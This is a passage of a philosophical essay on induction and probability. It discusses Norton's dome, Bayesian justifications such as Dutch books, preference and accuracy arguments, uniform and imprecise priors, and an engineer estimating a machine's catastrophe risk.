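The dome also depends on idealizations, namely a point mass, a perfectly rigid surface and an infinitely sharp curvature at the apex. Chen and Kuo replaced the point mass with a rigid sphere and calculated how long it would take to move a small distance from the apex. The time is finite for a point mass but infinite for a sphere of any radius above zero, so a sphere that is exactly at rest never leaves. This is because the sphere's centre follows a smoother path than the point of contact does, and near the top it loses height too slowly. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (2025) uses such results to draw a general distinction between physical and empirical possibility. The mass's spontaneous motion is physically possible, since it is consistent with Newton's laws, but not empirically possible,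 because it depends on idealizations that nobody can relax without losing the motion.

Norton had already conceded a similar point about the surface. If the apex is rounded off even slightly, the mass stays put, and the indeterminism appears only when the curvature becomes infinite. He replies that limits often behave like this. Engineers can calculate the forces in a loaded beam that has some elasticity, but the forces in a perfectly rigid beam are indeterminate, and nobody concludes from this that rigid beams are not Newtonian.

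These disputes matter less to the argument about probability than one might expect, because the argument in *Induction without Probabilities* (Norton 2007) requires only that a world with possibilities and no chances is conceivable. People readily reason deductively about imaginary systems, and a universal logic of induction ought to cover them too. Bayesians who reply that their calculus is only for ordinary systems concede that its use depends on facts about the system. This is a good argument against someone who claims that the calculus applies universally, but a Bayesian who recommends probabilities only for risks in the actual world gives up nothing of practical importance by leaving out the dome.

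Norton thinks similar problems arise in real science. General relativity allows very different universes to emerge from the big bang but contains no probabilities for them. In his view, cosmologists who call the even distribution of matter in the early universe very improbable are therefore adding probabilities to the theory. If he is right, the dome is an unusually clear example of a mistake that scientists sometimes make.

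### What a record of many domes would teach

The philosopher Richard Dawid used the dome to challenge Norton's own theory. If somebody could build a hundred domes, and the mass on every one started to slide after exactly 16.8 seconds, it would seem reasonable to expect the same of the next dome. Yet no fact in the physics of the dome would warrant that inference, so it would be a bad one according to Norton's theory.

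Norton replies that the answer depends on whether the observers still believe they know all the physics. If they have begun to doubt it, they may suspect an unknown mechanism, and their ideas about it will guide their predictions. If they remain certain, they should regard the hundred results as a coincidence and expect nothing in particular of the next dome. He compares them to a gambler who has seen a roulette wheel land on black twenty times running, which has a probability of about one in a million on a fair wheel without green pockets. A gambler who is sure the wheel is fair should still give black a probability of one half on the next spin, while one who suspects a hidden device may reasonably bet on black. Likewise, if the waiting times of many domes seemed to settle into stable frequencies, Norton thinks observers who were certain of the physics would have no reason to expect this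 to last.

Peden, in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, thinks the comparison fails. The past spins are irrelevant because the gambler knows that each spin has a fixed chance and is independent of the others. Observers of the dome have no such knowledge. They also can't call the hundred results an improbable coincidence, because the physics doesn't make a uniform record less probable than a varied one. For the same reason, the record gives them no grounds for doubting the physics.

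Peden nevertheless defends Norton's theory by looking for a local fact that would warrant the prediction. To strengthen the case, he raises the number of trials to 20,000. Suppose that the total number of trials, past and future, is finite, and that an unknown share of them last 16.8 seconds. In more than 99% of the possible ways of choosing 20,000 trials from the total, the share of 16.8-second trials is within one percentage point of the share in the total. This counting theorem holds whatever the true share is. Peden infers that the observed trials are probably representative, unless there is evidence that they are not, and hence that nearly all trials last 16.8 seconds. With only a hundred trials, the margin that covers 99% of selections would be about 13 percentage points in the least favourable case.

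The theorem is sound, but it applies to all possible selections, and the observers have only one, the trials that happened to come first. They can conclude that it is probably typical only if they assume that nothing made an untypical selection more likely. A Bayesian would have to state this assumption as a prior over selections. Peden replies that Norton does not demand proof of unbiased sampling in other cases, such as the melting point of bismuth, and that the possibility of bias is not evidence of it. That is a fair reading of Norton's examples. But if observers may always presume that a large sample is typical, the presumption looks much like the universal rule that Norton set out to avoid. Peden denies this, arguing that one must know that the population is finite and large enough, and that "lasting 16.8 seconds" is a property suitable for induction.

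Norton can hold his position consistently, but he must then say that an observer would learn nothing from 20,000 identical results. This is hard to accept because real observers are never certain that they know all the physics. If they gave even a small credence to a hidden mechanism that always takes 16.8 seconds, the record would make them nearly sure of it. So Norton's claim about records applies to the dome by stipulation and does not extend to machines, where an unknown mechanism is always possible and records can reveal it.

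### Real domes and vanishing noise

A real dome would have bumps, its atoms would jostle the mass, and its surface would sag slightly under the weight. Norton adds that quantum mechanics rules out placing a mass exactly on the apex and exactly at rest. A small hollow at the top might hold the mass forever. Without one, the mass would soon slide off, at a time that depended on the disturbances.

Chen and Kuo found that a sphere of radius ρ at the apex stays there if it is exactly at rest, but a small displacement grows, at first by a factor of about 2.7 in every period of √(ρ/g). For a sphere with a radius of one centimetre, this period is about 0.03 seconds. If physicists knew how strongly the atoms jostle the sphere, they could calculate a probability for each departure time. A real dome with steady, known disturbances would be a chance setup, so Norton's theory would permit probabilities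 for it.

One might try to find probabilities for the ideal dome by starting from a real one and letting the disturbances shrink to zero. Mathematicians have used this method on other equations with several solutions. They add a random force of strength ε, which usually gives the equation a unique solution for each path the force may take, and then study how the solutions behave as ε approaches zero. *Small Noise Perturbations in Multidimensional Case* (2021) calls this the zero-noise selection principle.

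In some cases, adding random noise and shrinking it toward zero selects a probability law. In the simplest standard example, a point on a line moves away from zero at a speed proportional to its distance from zero raised to a power between 0 and 1. Without noise, a point that starts at zero may stay there for any length of time and then leave in either direction. In the limit of vanishing noise, it leaves at once with probability 1 and is equally likely to go either way. Grotto, Romito and Viviani (2023), in *Zero-Noise Selection for Point Vortex Dynamics after Collapse*, studied idealized whirlpools that merge at a point, after which the equations no longer determine their motion. Vanishing noise gave a probability distribution over several ways the motion could continue.

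For the dome, a rough calculation suggests a similar outcome. It applies a random force of strength ε to the mass and assumes that the mass stays in contact with the surface. The random force dominates the motion until a time of the order of ε^(2/5), after which gravity carries the mass away. This time shrinks to zero as ε does, so in the limit the mass leaves immediately, in a random direction. The result is a probability distribution over directions, with no spread of waiting times. Vanpoucke and Wenmackers instead used infinitesimal disturbances (smaller than any ordinary positive number) and a uniform prior over the starting position and speed. Their method gives probability 1 to a single solution, so it also produces no spread of waiting times.

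These results depend on what one adds to the dome and then removes, so a Bayesian can't easily take them to show that the dome had chances all along. Rounding off the apex, however slightly, makes the mass stay forever, while random forces, however weak, make it leave at once. Grotto and colleagues mention the same contrast for their whirlpools, where a modification without randomness selects a single continuation.

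Combining the modifications can produce any waiting time. A sphere of radius ρ whose initial displacement is a small fraction ε of its radius takes roughly √(ρ/g) × ln(1/ε) to leave. If ρ and ε shrink together so that this product stays at five seconds, the ideal mass in the limit leaves after five seconds. If the product is instead held at a year, the mass leaves after a year. The limits therefore give information about various real or nearly real domes, but they do not reveal a chance in the ideal dome. This supports Norton's claim that anyone who assigns the ideal dome a probability law must first add something to the physics.

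An engineer facing a new kind of machine doesn't know what disturbances it has or whether they fix its chances. Norton remarks that people find it hard to judge the strength of their evidence when they are unsure of the facts that warrant inferences from it. This explains the engineer's difficulty, but not how to reason until those facts are known. If the engineer applied the three-valued logic to everything the evidence leaves open, a catastrophe next year and a safe century would both be "possible", and the engineer would still have to decide whether to switch the machine on.

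## The Bayesian case for assigning a number anyway

An engineer may have to decide whether to switch on a new machine while philosophers still disagree about warranting facts. Bayesians advise her to assign a probability to a catastrophe anyway. Their advice combines three claims that she could accept or reject separately. The coherence claim is that if she has numerical credences, they should obey the probability calculus. The precision claim is that she should have a single numerical credence in every proposition she considers. The warrant claim is that her evidence supports some particular credence, so that a very different number would be a mistake.

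Bayesians have tried to derive the probability calculus from facts about betting, preferences and accuracy. Norton thinks all these derivations assume what they set out to prove.

### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. The argument has four premises, and *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) treats the first two as parts of a single one:

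1. If someone has credence p in a proposition, the fair price for a bet that pays S if the proposition is true, and nothing otherwise, is p × S. They should be willing to buy or sell the bet at that price.
2. The fair price for several bets together is the sum of their separate prices (the "Package Principle").
3. If someone's credences break the rules of probability, there is a set of bets at their own prices on which they lose whatever happens. This is a mathematical theorem.
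4. It is irrational to have credences that expose one to a sure loss.

Suppose the engineer considers whether the machine's first catastrophe will come in its first decade, in its second decade, or at some time in the first twenty years. All three seem equally possible to her, as in Norton's logic for the dome, so she gives each a credence of 0.2. Her fair price for a $100 bet on any of them is then $20. A bookmaker sells her the bets on the two separate decades for $20 each and buys the twenty-year bet from her for $20, which leaves her $20 down. If the first catastrophe comes in either decade, she collects $100 on one bet and pays out $100 on another. If there is no catastrophe in the twenty years, no bet pays out. She loses $20 in every case. If she had priced the twenty-year bet at $40, these trades would not have guaranteed her a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently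 proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss.

The engineer could protect herself just as well by refusing to bet. Norton, in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, adds that she may never find a bet on which she is indifferent between the two sides. The Package Principle is also open to doubt. Susan Vineberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, because losing both would mean walking home. One bet can also interfere with another. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* gives the example of someone who has staked a large sum on buying no more bets that day, and so has good reason to refuse another at any price. And if a bookmaker reversed every bet in the engineer's book, she would be sure to gain $20. The philosopher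 Alan Hájek calls such a set of bets a "Czech book".

The best reply is that the argument is about inconsistent valuations rather than losing money. The two single-decade bets together pay the same as the twenty-year bet, yet the engineer values that payoff at $40 in one form and $20 in the other. Ramsey thought it absurd for a choice to depend on how the options are described. Brad Armendt, who defends the argument in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls the fault "divided-mind" inconsistency. The engineer's valuations conflict even if she never bets, which answers the objections about refusing bets and about friendly bookmakers. The reply still assumes that she has a valuation for each bet and that these valuations can be added together.

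### Is the argument circular?

In *Why Not Bayes*, a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton objects to every proof that beliefs or strengths of support must be probabilities. The premises of a valid proof must be at least as strong as its conclusion. Norton considers this conclusion contingent, true in some domains and false in others, so he expects the premises of each proof to already assume it in a disguised form. He compares philosophers who keep looking for a better proof to people trying to square the circle.

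He argues that the Dutch book argument relies on frequencies through its idea of a fair bet. Suppose someone makes the same bet on many similar propositions, and a share r of them are true. If each bet costs q × S and pays S when the proposition is true, the buyer gains (r − q) × S on average and the seller gains (q − r) × S. The two sides do equally well only if q equals r. Frequencies obey the probability calculus, so prices that are fair in this sense obey it too.

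But the first premise requires only that a person be *willing* to take either side, and people can be willing to do so at prices that match no possible frequencies, as the engineer was when she priced all three bets at $20. So the premise does not contain the whole calculus, and the argument also needs the Package Principle to show what is wrong with her prices. Vineberg reports a narrower version of the charge, from Brian Hedden, which seems correct. The price p × S is usually called fair because it gives the bet an expected value of zero. But that calculation weights the loss by 1 − p, which assumes that credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.

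Norton's general complaint proves less than he wants, because every valid argument has premises that together are at least as strong as its conclusion. Such an argument may still persuade someone who finds the premises more plausible than the conclusion. Norton answers that he objects only to proofs of contingent claims, but a Bayesian can reply that the coherence claim is a rule for holding opinions and doesn't restrict how the world can be. We therefore have to judge the premises one at a time.

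The most important premise for the engineer is that she has a price at which she would buy or sell any bet. Norton agrees that some people need such prices, for instance in casinos, insurance and futures markets, and he thinks their circumstances warrant the probability calculus. Other circumstances might warrant something else. Bamber (2022), in *Rational Degree of Belief Ceases to Be Additive*, measures beliefs by the prices at which people buy and sell promissory notes, and argues that rational degrees of belief stop being additive when the betting environment changes. An engineer who isn't trading has no obvious reason to set such prices.

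### From preferences to probabilities

Ramsey, and later Leonard Savage in 1954, tried to derive credences from a person's preferences among acts in general. They assume that a rational person's preferences meet certain conditions, which Savage states in seven postulates. For example, the person can rank any two acts, and anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Their representation theorems show that, if the conditions hold, there are probabilities and utilities (numbers for how much the person values each result) such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The argument also assumes that these probabilities are the person's credences.

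Comparing bets is one way to put a number on the engineer's credence that the machine will have a serious accident within ten years. She chooses between a prize if the accident happens and the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she prefers the bet on the accident when 12 balls are red, and the urn when 13 are, her credence is between 12% and 13%. A larger urn would narrow the range. The method assumes that the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the accident happens, so it is useless for a catastrophe after which nobody would want money.

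Norton attacks transitivity, the condition about A, B and C. He sees no reason why he can't prefer apple pie to cherry, cherry to apricot, and apricot to apple. The standard reply is the "money pump". Someone with these preferences who has an apricot pie should be willing to pay $1 to swap it for cherry, another $1 to swap the cherry for apple, and a third to swap the apple for apricot. They would end up with the original pie and $3 less. Norton quotes Patrick Maher's objection that this happens only to people who make each trade without thinking about the next one. The objection weakens the money pump, but the pie example does little to help the engineer, who could accept transitivity and still have no number.

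She cannot rank every pair of acts. Suppose she prefers to bet on the accident when the urn has 5 or fewer red balls, and on drawing a red ball when it has 40 or more, but has no preference in between. This isn't ordinary indifference, because if she were exactly indifferent at 20 red balls, adding one more would make her prefer the urn, and it doesn't. Because her ranking is incomplete, the theorem doesn't yield a single probability for her. Norton's charge of circularity is much stronger here than it was against the Dutch book, because this argument for precise probabilities assumes precise preferences.

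A Bayesian can answer that a complete ranking is an ideal, and that the engineer should complete hers because she may have to choose. This gives her a practical reason to have a number, but no evidence for one. Christensen (2001), who is sympathetic to the conclusion, raises a related difficulty for both the betting and the preference arguments in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*. They tie beliefs to preferences, which do not clearly belong to the study of what one should believe. Norton imagines an enlightened Buddhist with no material desires, who would have no beliefs at all if beliefs consisted of a willingness to bet.

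### The accuracy argument

In 1998 James Joyce proposed an argument that doesn't rely on bets or preferences. One premise is that credences are numbers from 0 to 1 and are better the closer they are to the truth, which counts as 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. Another premise specifies how to measure the distance. The simplest choice is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the credences and these truth values, so lower scores are better.

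Suppose the engineer has a credence of 0.3 that there will be an accident and 0.5 that there won't. If there is an accident, her score is 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. If there isn't, it is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34. Coherent credences of 0.4 and 0.6 would have given her lower scores, 0.72 and 0.32, and so been more accurate in both cases. Mathematicians have proved that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate whatever happens. The final premise is a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* calls Dominance, which forbids choosing an option if another is better in every possible state of the world.

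In *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, Norton shows how much the accuracy argument for probabilities depends on squaring the errors. Suppose that exactly one of three outcomes will occur and a person gives all three the same credence. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the credences and the truth values (1 for the outcome that occurs, 0 for the others), and lower scores are better. The best credence under this rule is 1/3. If the exponent is 2.01 instead of 2, the best credence is about 0.335, and the three credences add up to slightly more than 1. With 28 outcomes and an exponent of 4, the best credence is 1/4, and the total is 7. If the absolute differences are not squared, three credences of 1/3 score 4/3 whichever outcome occurs, while three credences of zero score 1, which is the best score any equal credences can get.

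Bayesians exclude such measures by requiring a *strictly proper* scoring rule, under which someone with coherent credences always expects those credences to score better than any others. The Brier score is strictly proper. If the probability of an accident is p, the expected penalty for a credence x is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which is lowest when x = p. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950 because forecasters were adjusting their forecasts to suit the way their employers measured performance. Norton accepts that use, since the forecasts were already probabilities, but he objects to using a rule designed for probabilities to prove that credences must be probabilities.

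Joyce's best reply uses the example of someone who knows that a die is fair and so should have a credence of 1/6 in each face. If we measure inaccuracy by adding up the plain differences between credences and truth values, these credences receive a penalty of 5/3, while a credence of zero in every face receives a penalty of only 1. The person would therefore score better by abandoning what they know. Joyce concludes that an acceptable measure must not rule out coherent credences in advance. Together with the idea that someone with rational credences should not expect other credences to score better, this requirement leads to strictly proper scoring rules. Norton answers that if we choose the measure to allow probabilities in this way, the theorem then rules out everything else.

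Norton agrees that credences should match known chances, so he has a reason to use a strictly proper rule for dice. The dispute is about whether the same rule must apply to the machine. Joyce needs a single measure of accuracy for all subjects, while Norton can say that the measure, like the rest of inductive logic, depends on the domain. Neither has shown that the other is wrong, but Norton would have to explain what accuracy is for a numerical credence about the machine, if it differs from accuracy for a die.

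This argument doesn't apply to the engineer who has no preference between 5 and 40 red balls, because it starts from numerical credences and she hasn't given any. Like the Dutch book argument, it supports the coherence claim for people who have such credences but doesn't support the precision claim.

### What could make one prior better than another

None of these arguments establishes the warrant claim. Suppose one engineer assigns a catastrophe a credence of one in a million and another assigns it one half. If each assigns the remaining credence to there being no catastrophe, no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against either of them, and no other credences are certain to be more accurate than theirs. Their preferences can also satisfy all of Savage's postulates. Yet they would make very different decisions about the machine.

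Subjective Bayesians such as de Finetti accept this result. For them a prior needs no justification beyond coherence, and both engineers are entitled to their opinions until evidence changes them. As with the dome, they can tell Norton that they never meant their priors to describe what the evidence supports. But then they cannot tell a government that the first engineer's figure is better than the second's. Norton adds that once a calculation combines opinion with evidence, the two are almost impossible to separate.

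Objective Bayesians such as Edwin Jaynes hold that each body of evidence has one correct prior. They usually try to find it by spreading probability as evenly as the evidence permits. If they are right, at least one of the engineers has made a mistake. This kind of Bayesianism is the closest to Norton's own project because it concerns what the evidence supports. He objects mainly that the rules for finding the correct prior are arbitrary.

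Jaynes, following the physicist Richard Cox, also tried to derive the probability calculus from conditions on support. They assumed that strengths of support are real numbers, that the support for a claim determines the support for its negation, and that the support for "A and B" depends in a fixed way on the support for B and the support for A given B. Norton rejects the condition about negation because it rules out neutral evidence from the start. He holds that when a claim has no support, its negation may have full support or, if the evidence is neutral, no support either. Even if the derivation succeeded, it would give only the rules for combining probabilities, and the objective Bayesian would still have to find the prior.

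Subjective and objective Bayesians both place their norms directly on priors. In *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, Hanti Lin (2025) suggests placing some norms on posteriors and working backwards to priors. Because Bayesians calculate posteriors from priors by a fixed rule, any restriction on posteriors also restricts priors. One such norm, which Abner Shimony proposed in 1970, is that for every hypothesis under serious consideration, some possible evidence should raise its credence above one half. Lin also defends stronger norms, which require credences to approach the truth as evidence accumulates.

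Lin's example is the question of whether all ravens are black, on the assumption that any exception would turn up eventually. Suppose someone gives "yes" a prior of 1% and divides the other 99% over the possible positions of the first exception, half for the first raven, a quarter for the second, and so on. After n black ravens in a row, the credence in "yes" is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/2ⁿ)

The credence in "yes" passes one half at the seventh raven and approaches 1. A prior of zero would never rise, so Lin's norm forbids it. The norm also forbids an arrangement that de Finetti allows, which assigns none of the 99% to any particular raven. The credence in "yes" would then stay at 1% however many black ravens appeared.

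Lin gives priors a justification other than personal opinion or an even spread. But the norm excludes only closed-minded priors and leaves a huge range of others. A prior of one in a million for "yes" also satisfies it, and takes twenty black ravens to pass one half instead of seven. Knowing that both priors would lead to the truth in the long run is little help to an engineer who needs a figure before the machine's first year of operation, especially if the first exception would be a catastrophe.

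### Whether actions reveal a probability

People who refuse to state a probability still have to act, and a Bayesian may say that their actions imply one. Suppose that running the machine would earn $1 billion if it is safe and cost $99 billion if it causes a catastrophe. Anyone who wants to maximise expected money should run it only if the probability of a catastrophe is below 1%. An engineer who switches it on is therefore treating the probability as below 1%, even if she refuses to state one.

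However, she has revealed only a limit on her credence, since one in a thousand and one in a billion would have led to the same decision. Finding a single figure would require knowing her choices at many different stakes and assuming that they fit together as Savage requires. And if she leaves the machine off because the law forbids her to run it, or because she refuses to do anything that might cause a catastrophe, her choice doesn't show that she considers a catastrophe at least 1% probable.

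A bet that someone can take from either side is a better test. Consider a note that pays $100 if the machine has a serious accident within ten years. The engineer would buy it for up to $5 and sell it for $40 or more. No single credence fits this behaviour, because she would refuse to buy the note at $10, as if her credence were at most 10%, and refuse to sell it at $30, as if her credence were at least 30%. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book Norton discusses, describes such a person by a lower probability of 0.05 and an upper probability of 0.40. He thinks people with little information ought to have a gap of this kind, and having one does not expose them to a Dutch book.

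A Bayesian can say that someone whose buying and selling prices for a bet differ still has a precise credence. Hájek initially assumes that people are indifferent between buying and selling a bet at their price, but real traders have reasons not to be. Insurers need a margin for their costs. The engineer may suspect that a trader who is eager to deal knows more than she does. A seller also receives money at once and pays later, if at all. These reasons explain many gaps between buying and selling prices well. But if people can have a credence that their prices don't reveal, those prices can't prove that everyone has one, which is what the argument that actions reveal a probability was supposed to prove.

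The gap can make the engineer miss a sure gain. Refusing to sell the accident note for less than $40 is equivalent to refusing to pay more than $60 for a note that pays $100 if there is *no* accident. Suppose the trader offers her the accident note for $20 and the no-accident note for $65. Each is too expensive for her on its own, but together they cost $85 and are certain to pay $100. Someone who traded on a single credence would buy at least one of them, since the first is a bargain for any credence in an accident above 20% and the second for any below 35%. The engineer can avoid the mistake by considering the two offers together, just as Maher's careful trader avoids the money pump. But if the second offer comes as a surprise after the first has expired, she misses the gain and could not have foreseen it.

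Declining the trader's notes leaves her no worse off, but she still has to choose whether to run the machine. Sometimes her range is enough to decide. With $1 billion to gain and $99 billion to lose, she should leave the machine off at any probability from 5% to 40%. If a catastrophe would cost only $4 billion, the break-even probability is 20%, which lies inside her range, so she needs something more. She might adopt a rule of caution, or pick a figure such as 10% and run the machine. She should then keep her other credences consistent with that figure, but her need to decide is not evidence that 10% is a better estimate than 30%.

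## Uniform priors and sets of priors as expressions of ignorance

An engineer who has to settle on a single probability would like it to express only her ignorance. The traditional method is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing favours any of them over the others. The principle works for dice, but Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, attributes this to how people make and roll them. The engineer needs a rule that works when she knows of no such physical facts.

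### Equal probability depends on the description

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how probable it is that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. There are at least three ways to treat all chords equally:

- Choose both ends at random on the circumference. If one end is at a corner of the triangle, the chord is longer than the side when the other end falls on the opposite third of the circumference. The probability is 1/3.
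- Choose a radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than the side when the point lies on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer than the side when the midpoint lies within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

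Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, reports that Bertrand took the conflict as a sign that the problem was badly posed.

The engineer's problem is just as ambiguous. Suppose she knows that the machine fails at a constant rate and that its mean time to failure is between 1 and 100 years. If she gives the mean time a uniform prior, the probability that it exceeds 50 years is about 51%. But she could equally describe the machine by its failure rate, which is one divided by the mean time and so lies between 0.01 and 1 per year. With a uniform prior over the rate, the probability that the mean time exceeds 50 years is only 1%. The probability of a failure in the first year is about 4% with the first prior and about 37% with the second. She is ignorant of both quantities, but she can't have a uniform prior over both.

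### Jaynes's appeal to invariance

Jaynes thought the wording of a problem often determines the right prior. Bertrand didn't mention the circle's size or position, so the answer should stay the same if the circle is enlarged or moved slightly. Of the three methods, only the one that gives 1/2 meets this condition. Jaynes checked it by throwing straws onto a circle drawn on the floor. But throwing straws from a height without aiming is itself a chance setup. A different setup, which used two spinning pointers to choose the ends of the chord, would produce long chords a third of the time.

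He used a similar argument for an unknown time constant τ. Someone ignorant of it should have the same prior whether they measure it in minutes or seconds. The only prior that meets this condition has a density proportional to 1/τ. It gives equal probability to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio, so a mean time between 1 and 10 years is as probable as one between 10 and 100. The prior has the same form for rates as for mean times, so the engineer gets a probability of about 17% for a failure of her machine in the first year, whichever quantity she uses.

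However, she has to supply the limits of 1 and 100 years herself, because without limits the total probability would be infinite. If she raises the upper limit to 10,000 years, the probability of a failure in the first year falls to about 9%. Norton also denies that the person using minutes and the person using seconds are in the same state of knowledge. They know how their units are related, and therefore that one of them will get a number 60 times the other's.

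He accepts the appeal to invariance only when two descriptions are perfectly symmetric. One of his examples is a mixture of wine and water in which the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water is too. A uniform prior over the first ratio gives a probability of 1/3 that there is more wine than water, and a uniform prior over the second gives 2/3. A density proportional to 1/x treats the two ratios alike, but so do infinitely many other densities.

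With greater ignorance, the problem is that no prior meets all the conditions. Suppose we know only that some quantity x is between 0 and 1. We know exactly as much about 1 − x, and also about

1 − √(2x − x²)

Both transformations leave the range unchanged, and applying either of them twice gives x again. If replacing x by 1 − x makes no difference to the prior, the probability below 0.5 must equal the probability above 0.5. If the other transformation also makes no difference, the probability below 0.5 must equal the probability above 0.134 as well, so there can be no probability between 0.134 and 0.5. Norton repeats the argument for other values of x to show that there can't be any probability anywhere.

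Jaynes acknowledged the difficulty in 1973, when he wrote that a problem can leave so much unspecified that no solution satisfies every invariance. In his last book, he dismissed "complete initial ignorance" as too vague to define a mathematical problem. Norton calls this circular, because the only evidence of vagueness is that Jaynes's method fails. A Bayesian might add that nobody is completely ignorant about a real machine. That is surely true, but then the engineer has to single out the prior from something she knows, rather than from her ignorance.

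### Ignorance that does not add up

Keynes, who gave the principle of indifference its name, discussed a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. If we have no reason to prefer any of the three, the principle gives France a probability of 1/3. If we combine Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles, it gives France 1/2. Most writers have blamed the principle for this inconsistency, but Norton blames the assumption that equal degrees of belief must be probabilities. He considers the principle close to a platitude, since it only tells us not to favour one possibility over another without a reason.

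If a degree of belief, I, expresses ignorance, then France, Ireland and Great Britain each have the value I in the list of three countries. In the shorter list, France and the British Isles must have equal values. France appears in both lists, so the British Isles also have the value I. Ireland, Great Britain and the two together therefore have the same degree of belief, which is impossible for probabilities unless at least one of the countries has a probability of zero.

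One might object that the two lists are not symmetric, since one is longer. Norton has another argument that avoids this objection. If we have no idea whether a claim is true, we have no more reason to believe it than to believe its negation. Let A be "the machine fails this year" and B "the machine fails this decade". B has at least as much support as A, because A entails B. Likewise, not-A has at least as much support as not-B, because not-B entails not-A. But if each claim has the same value as its negation, A also has at least as much support as B. So A and B have the same value, and a similar argument extends this to every claim that the evidence leaves open. The result is the three-valued logic that Norton uses for the dome, with I in place of "possible".

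The argument is valid, but very few people are this ignorant about anything. An engineer who gave the same value to "the machine fails within the next second" and to its negation would be ignoring what she knows about machines in general. Norton's argument shows what complete ignorance would be like, but does not settle how to represent the much more common case of knowing a little. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, makes a related point that applies even to partial ignorance. He considers uncertainty the default and thinks that being in a position to treat a claim as a risk is a "cognitive achievement", which indifference principles make look trivial.

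### Not supporting a claim and counting against it

Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, compares two theories about other universes. According to the first, a random process produces universes, with known probabilities spread over a huge range of values for Planck's constant. According to the second, there are universes with different values, but we have no information about what those values are. Take the claim that the constant in a given other universe lies within a certain narrow interval. Under the first theory, our evidence strongly supports the claim's negation, and a low probability expresses this correctly. Under the second, our evidence supports neither the claim nor its negation, but a Bayesian who spreads probability evenly over the possible values will still give the claim a low probability.

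Adding up many such probabilities can make ignorance look like knowledge. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that only one possible world is empty while infinitely many contain something, so if all of them are equally probable, the probability that there is nothing at all is zero. Norton calls this the inductive disjunctive fallacy. An engineer would commit it if she listed 1,000 courses that the machine's first year might take, only one of them catastrophic, and concluded that the machine was 99.9% safe. A colleague who distinguished 999 kinds of catastrophe from a single safe outcome would conclude that it was 0.1% safe. (Some arguments about advanced AI count its possible goals in a similar way.)

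An arbitrary prior can also determine the result even after a great deal of evidence. Norton imagines a constant with infinitely many possible values. Somebody who knows nothing about it gives the 135th value a prior of 0.00095 and the 136th a prior of 0.00005. If the evidence rules out all the other values, this person will be 95% sure of the 135th, although neither the background knowledge nor the evidence favours it over the 136th.

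A Bayesian can distinguish ignorance from unfavourable evidence by how credences would change in response to new evidence. Someone who knows that a coin is fair will ignore a run of heads, while someone who started at 50% out of ignorance will raise their credence in heads. This difference partly answers Norton, but both people have the same credence before the tosses, and a risk estimate usually includes only that credence.

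### A thousand trials without a failure

Suppose that the machine completes 1,000 runs without failing. Assume also that the runs are identical and independent, so that each has the same unknown chance p of failure. This assumption makes the machine a chance setup, like the bent coin. It would be wrong if, for example, the operators had run the machine at half power and now planned to run it at full power. Given the assumption, the probability of the record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, and Bayes' theorem gives the following credences in a failure on the next run:

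| Prior | Before any runs | After 1,000 runs without failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over p | 1/2 | 1/1002 |
| Jeffreys prior, density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 1/2 | 1/2002 |
| Massed near zero, density proportional to 1/p^0.999 | about 1/1000 | about 1/1,000,000 |
| Uniform over all sequences of results | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The statistician Harold Jeffreys designed his prior so that it does not depend on how one describes the unknown quantity. After 1,000 runs without failure, it gives half the estimate that the uniform prior does. Concentrating the prior even closer to zero can make the estimate as small as one likes.

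The last row is another consequence of the principle of indifference. Someone might give the same probability to each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of success and failure in 1,000 runs. Every run would then be like the toss of a fair coin, and the engineer would learn nothing from the record. Norton recounts that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap first tried this assignment in his inductive logic, then replaced it with one that favoured similar results because he wanted past cases to count as evidence about new ones. Norton argues that Carnap got this from an additional assumption, not from the probability calculus.

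The record does count strongly against high values of p. If p were 0.003, a run of 1,000 successes would have a probability of only about 5%, so statisticians call 3/1000 the 95% upper limit. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that p is below 0.003, which would again require a prior. But anyone initially undecided between p = 1/100 and p = 1/1,000,000 will become almost certain that 1/100 is wrong.

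The record sets no corresponding lower limit on p. It has a probability of about 90% if p is 1/10,000, 99.9% if p is 1/1,000,000 and 100% if p is zero. The likelihood ratio between the last two values is about 1.001, so the record barely changes the odds between them. If one engineer reports a risk of one in a thousand and another reports one in a million, the difference comes from their priors. They could need millions of runs to learn whose estimate was closer.

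### Replacing one prior with a set

The engineer could avoid choosing among these priors by using a set of them. This is the basic idea of imprecise probability, which represents a person's opinion by a set or range of probabilities. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, explains it with an analogy from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a committee represents one person's opinion. The members have different priors, but they all update on the same evidence by Bayes' theorem. The person holds only the opinions that all the members share.

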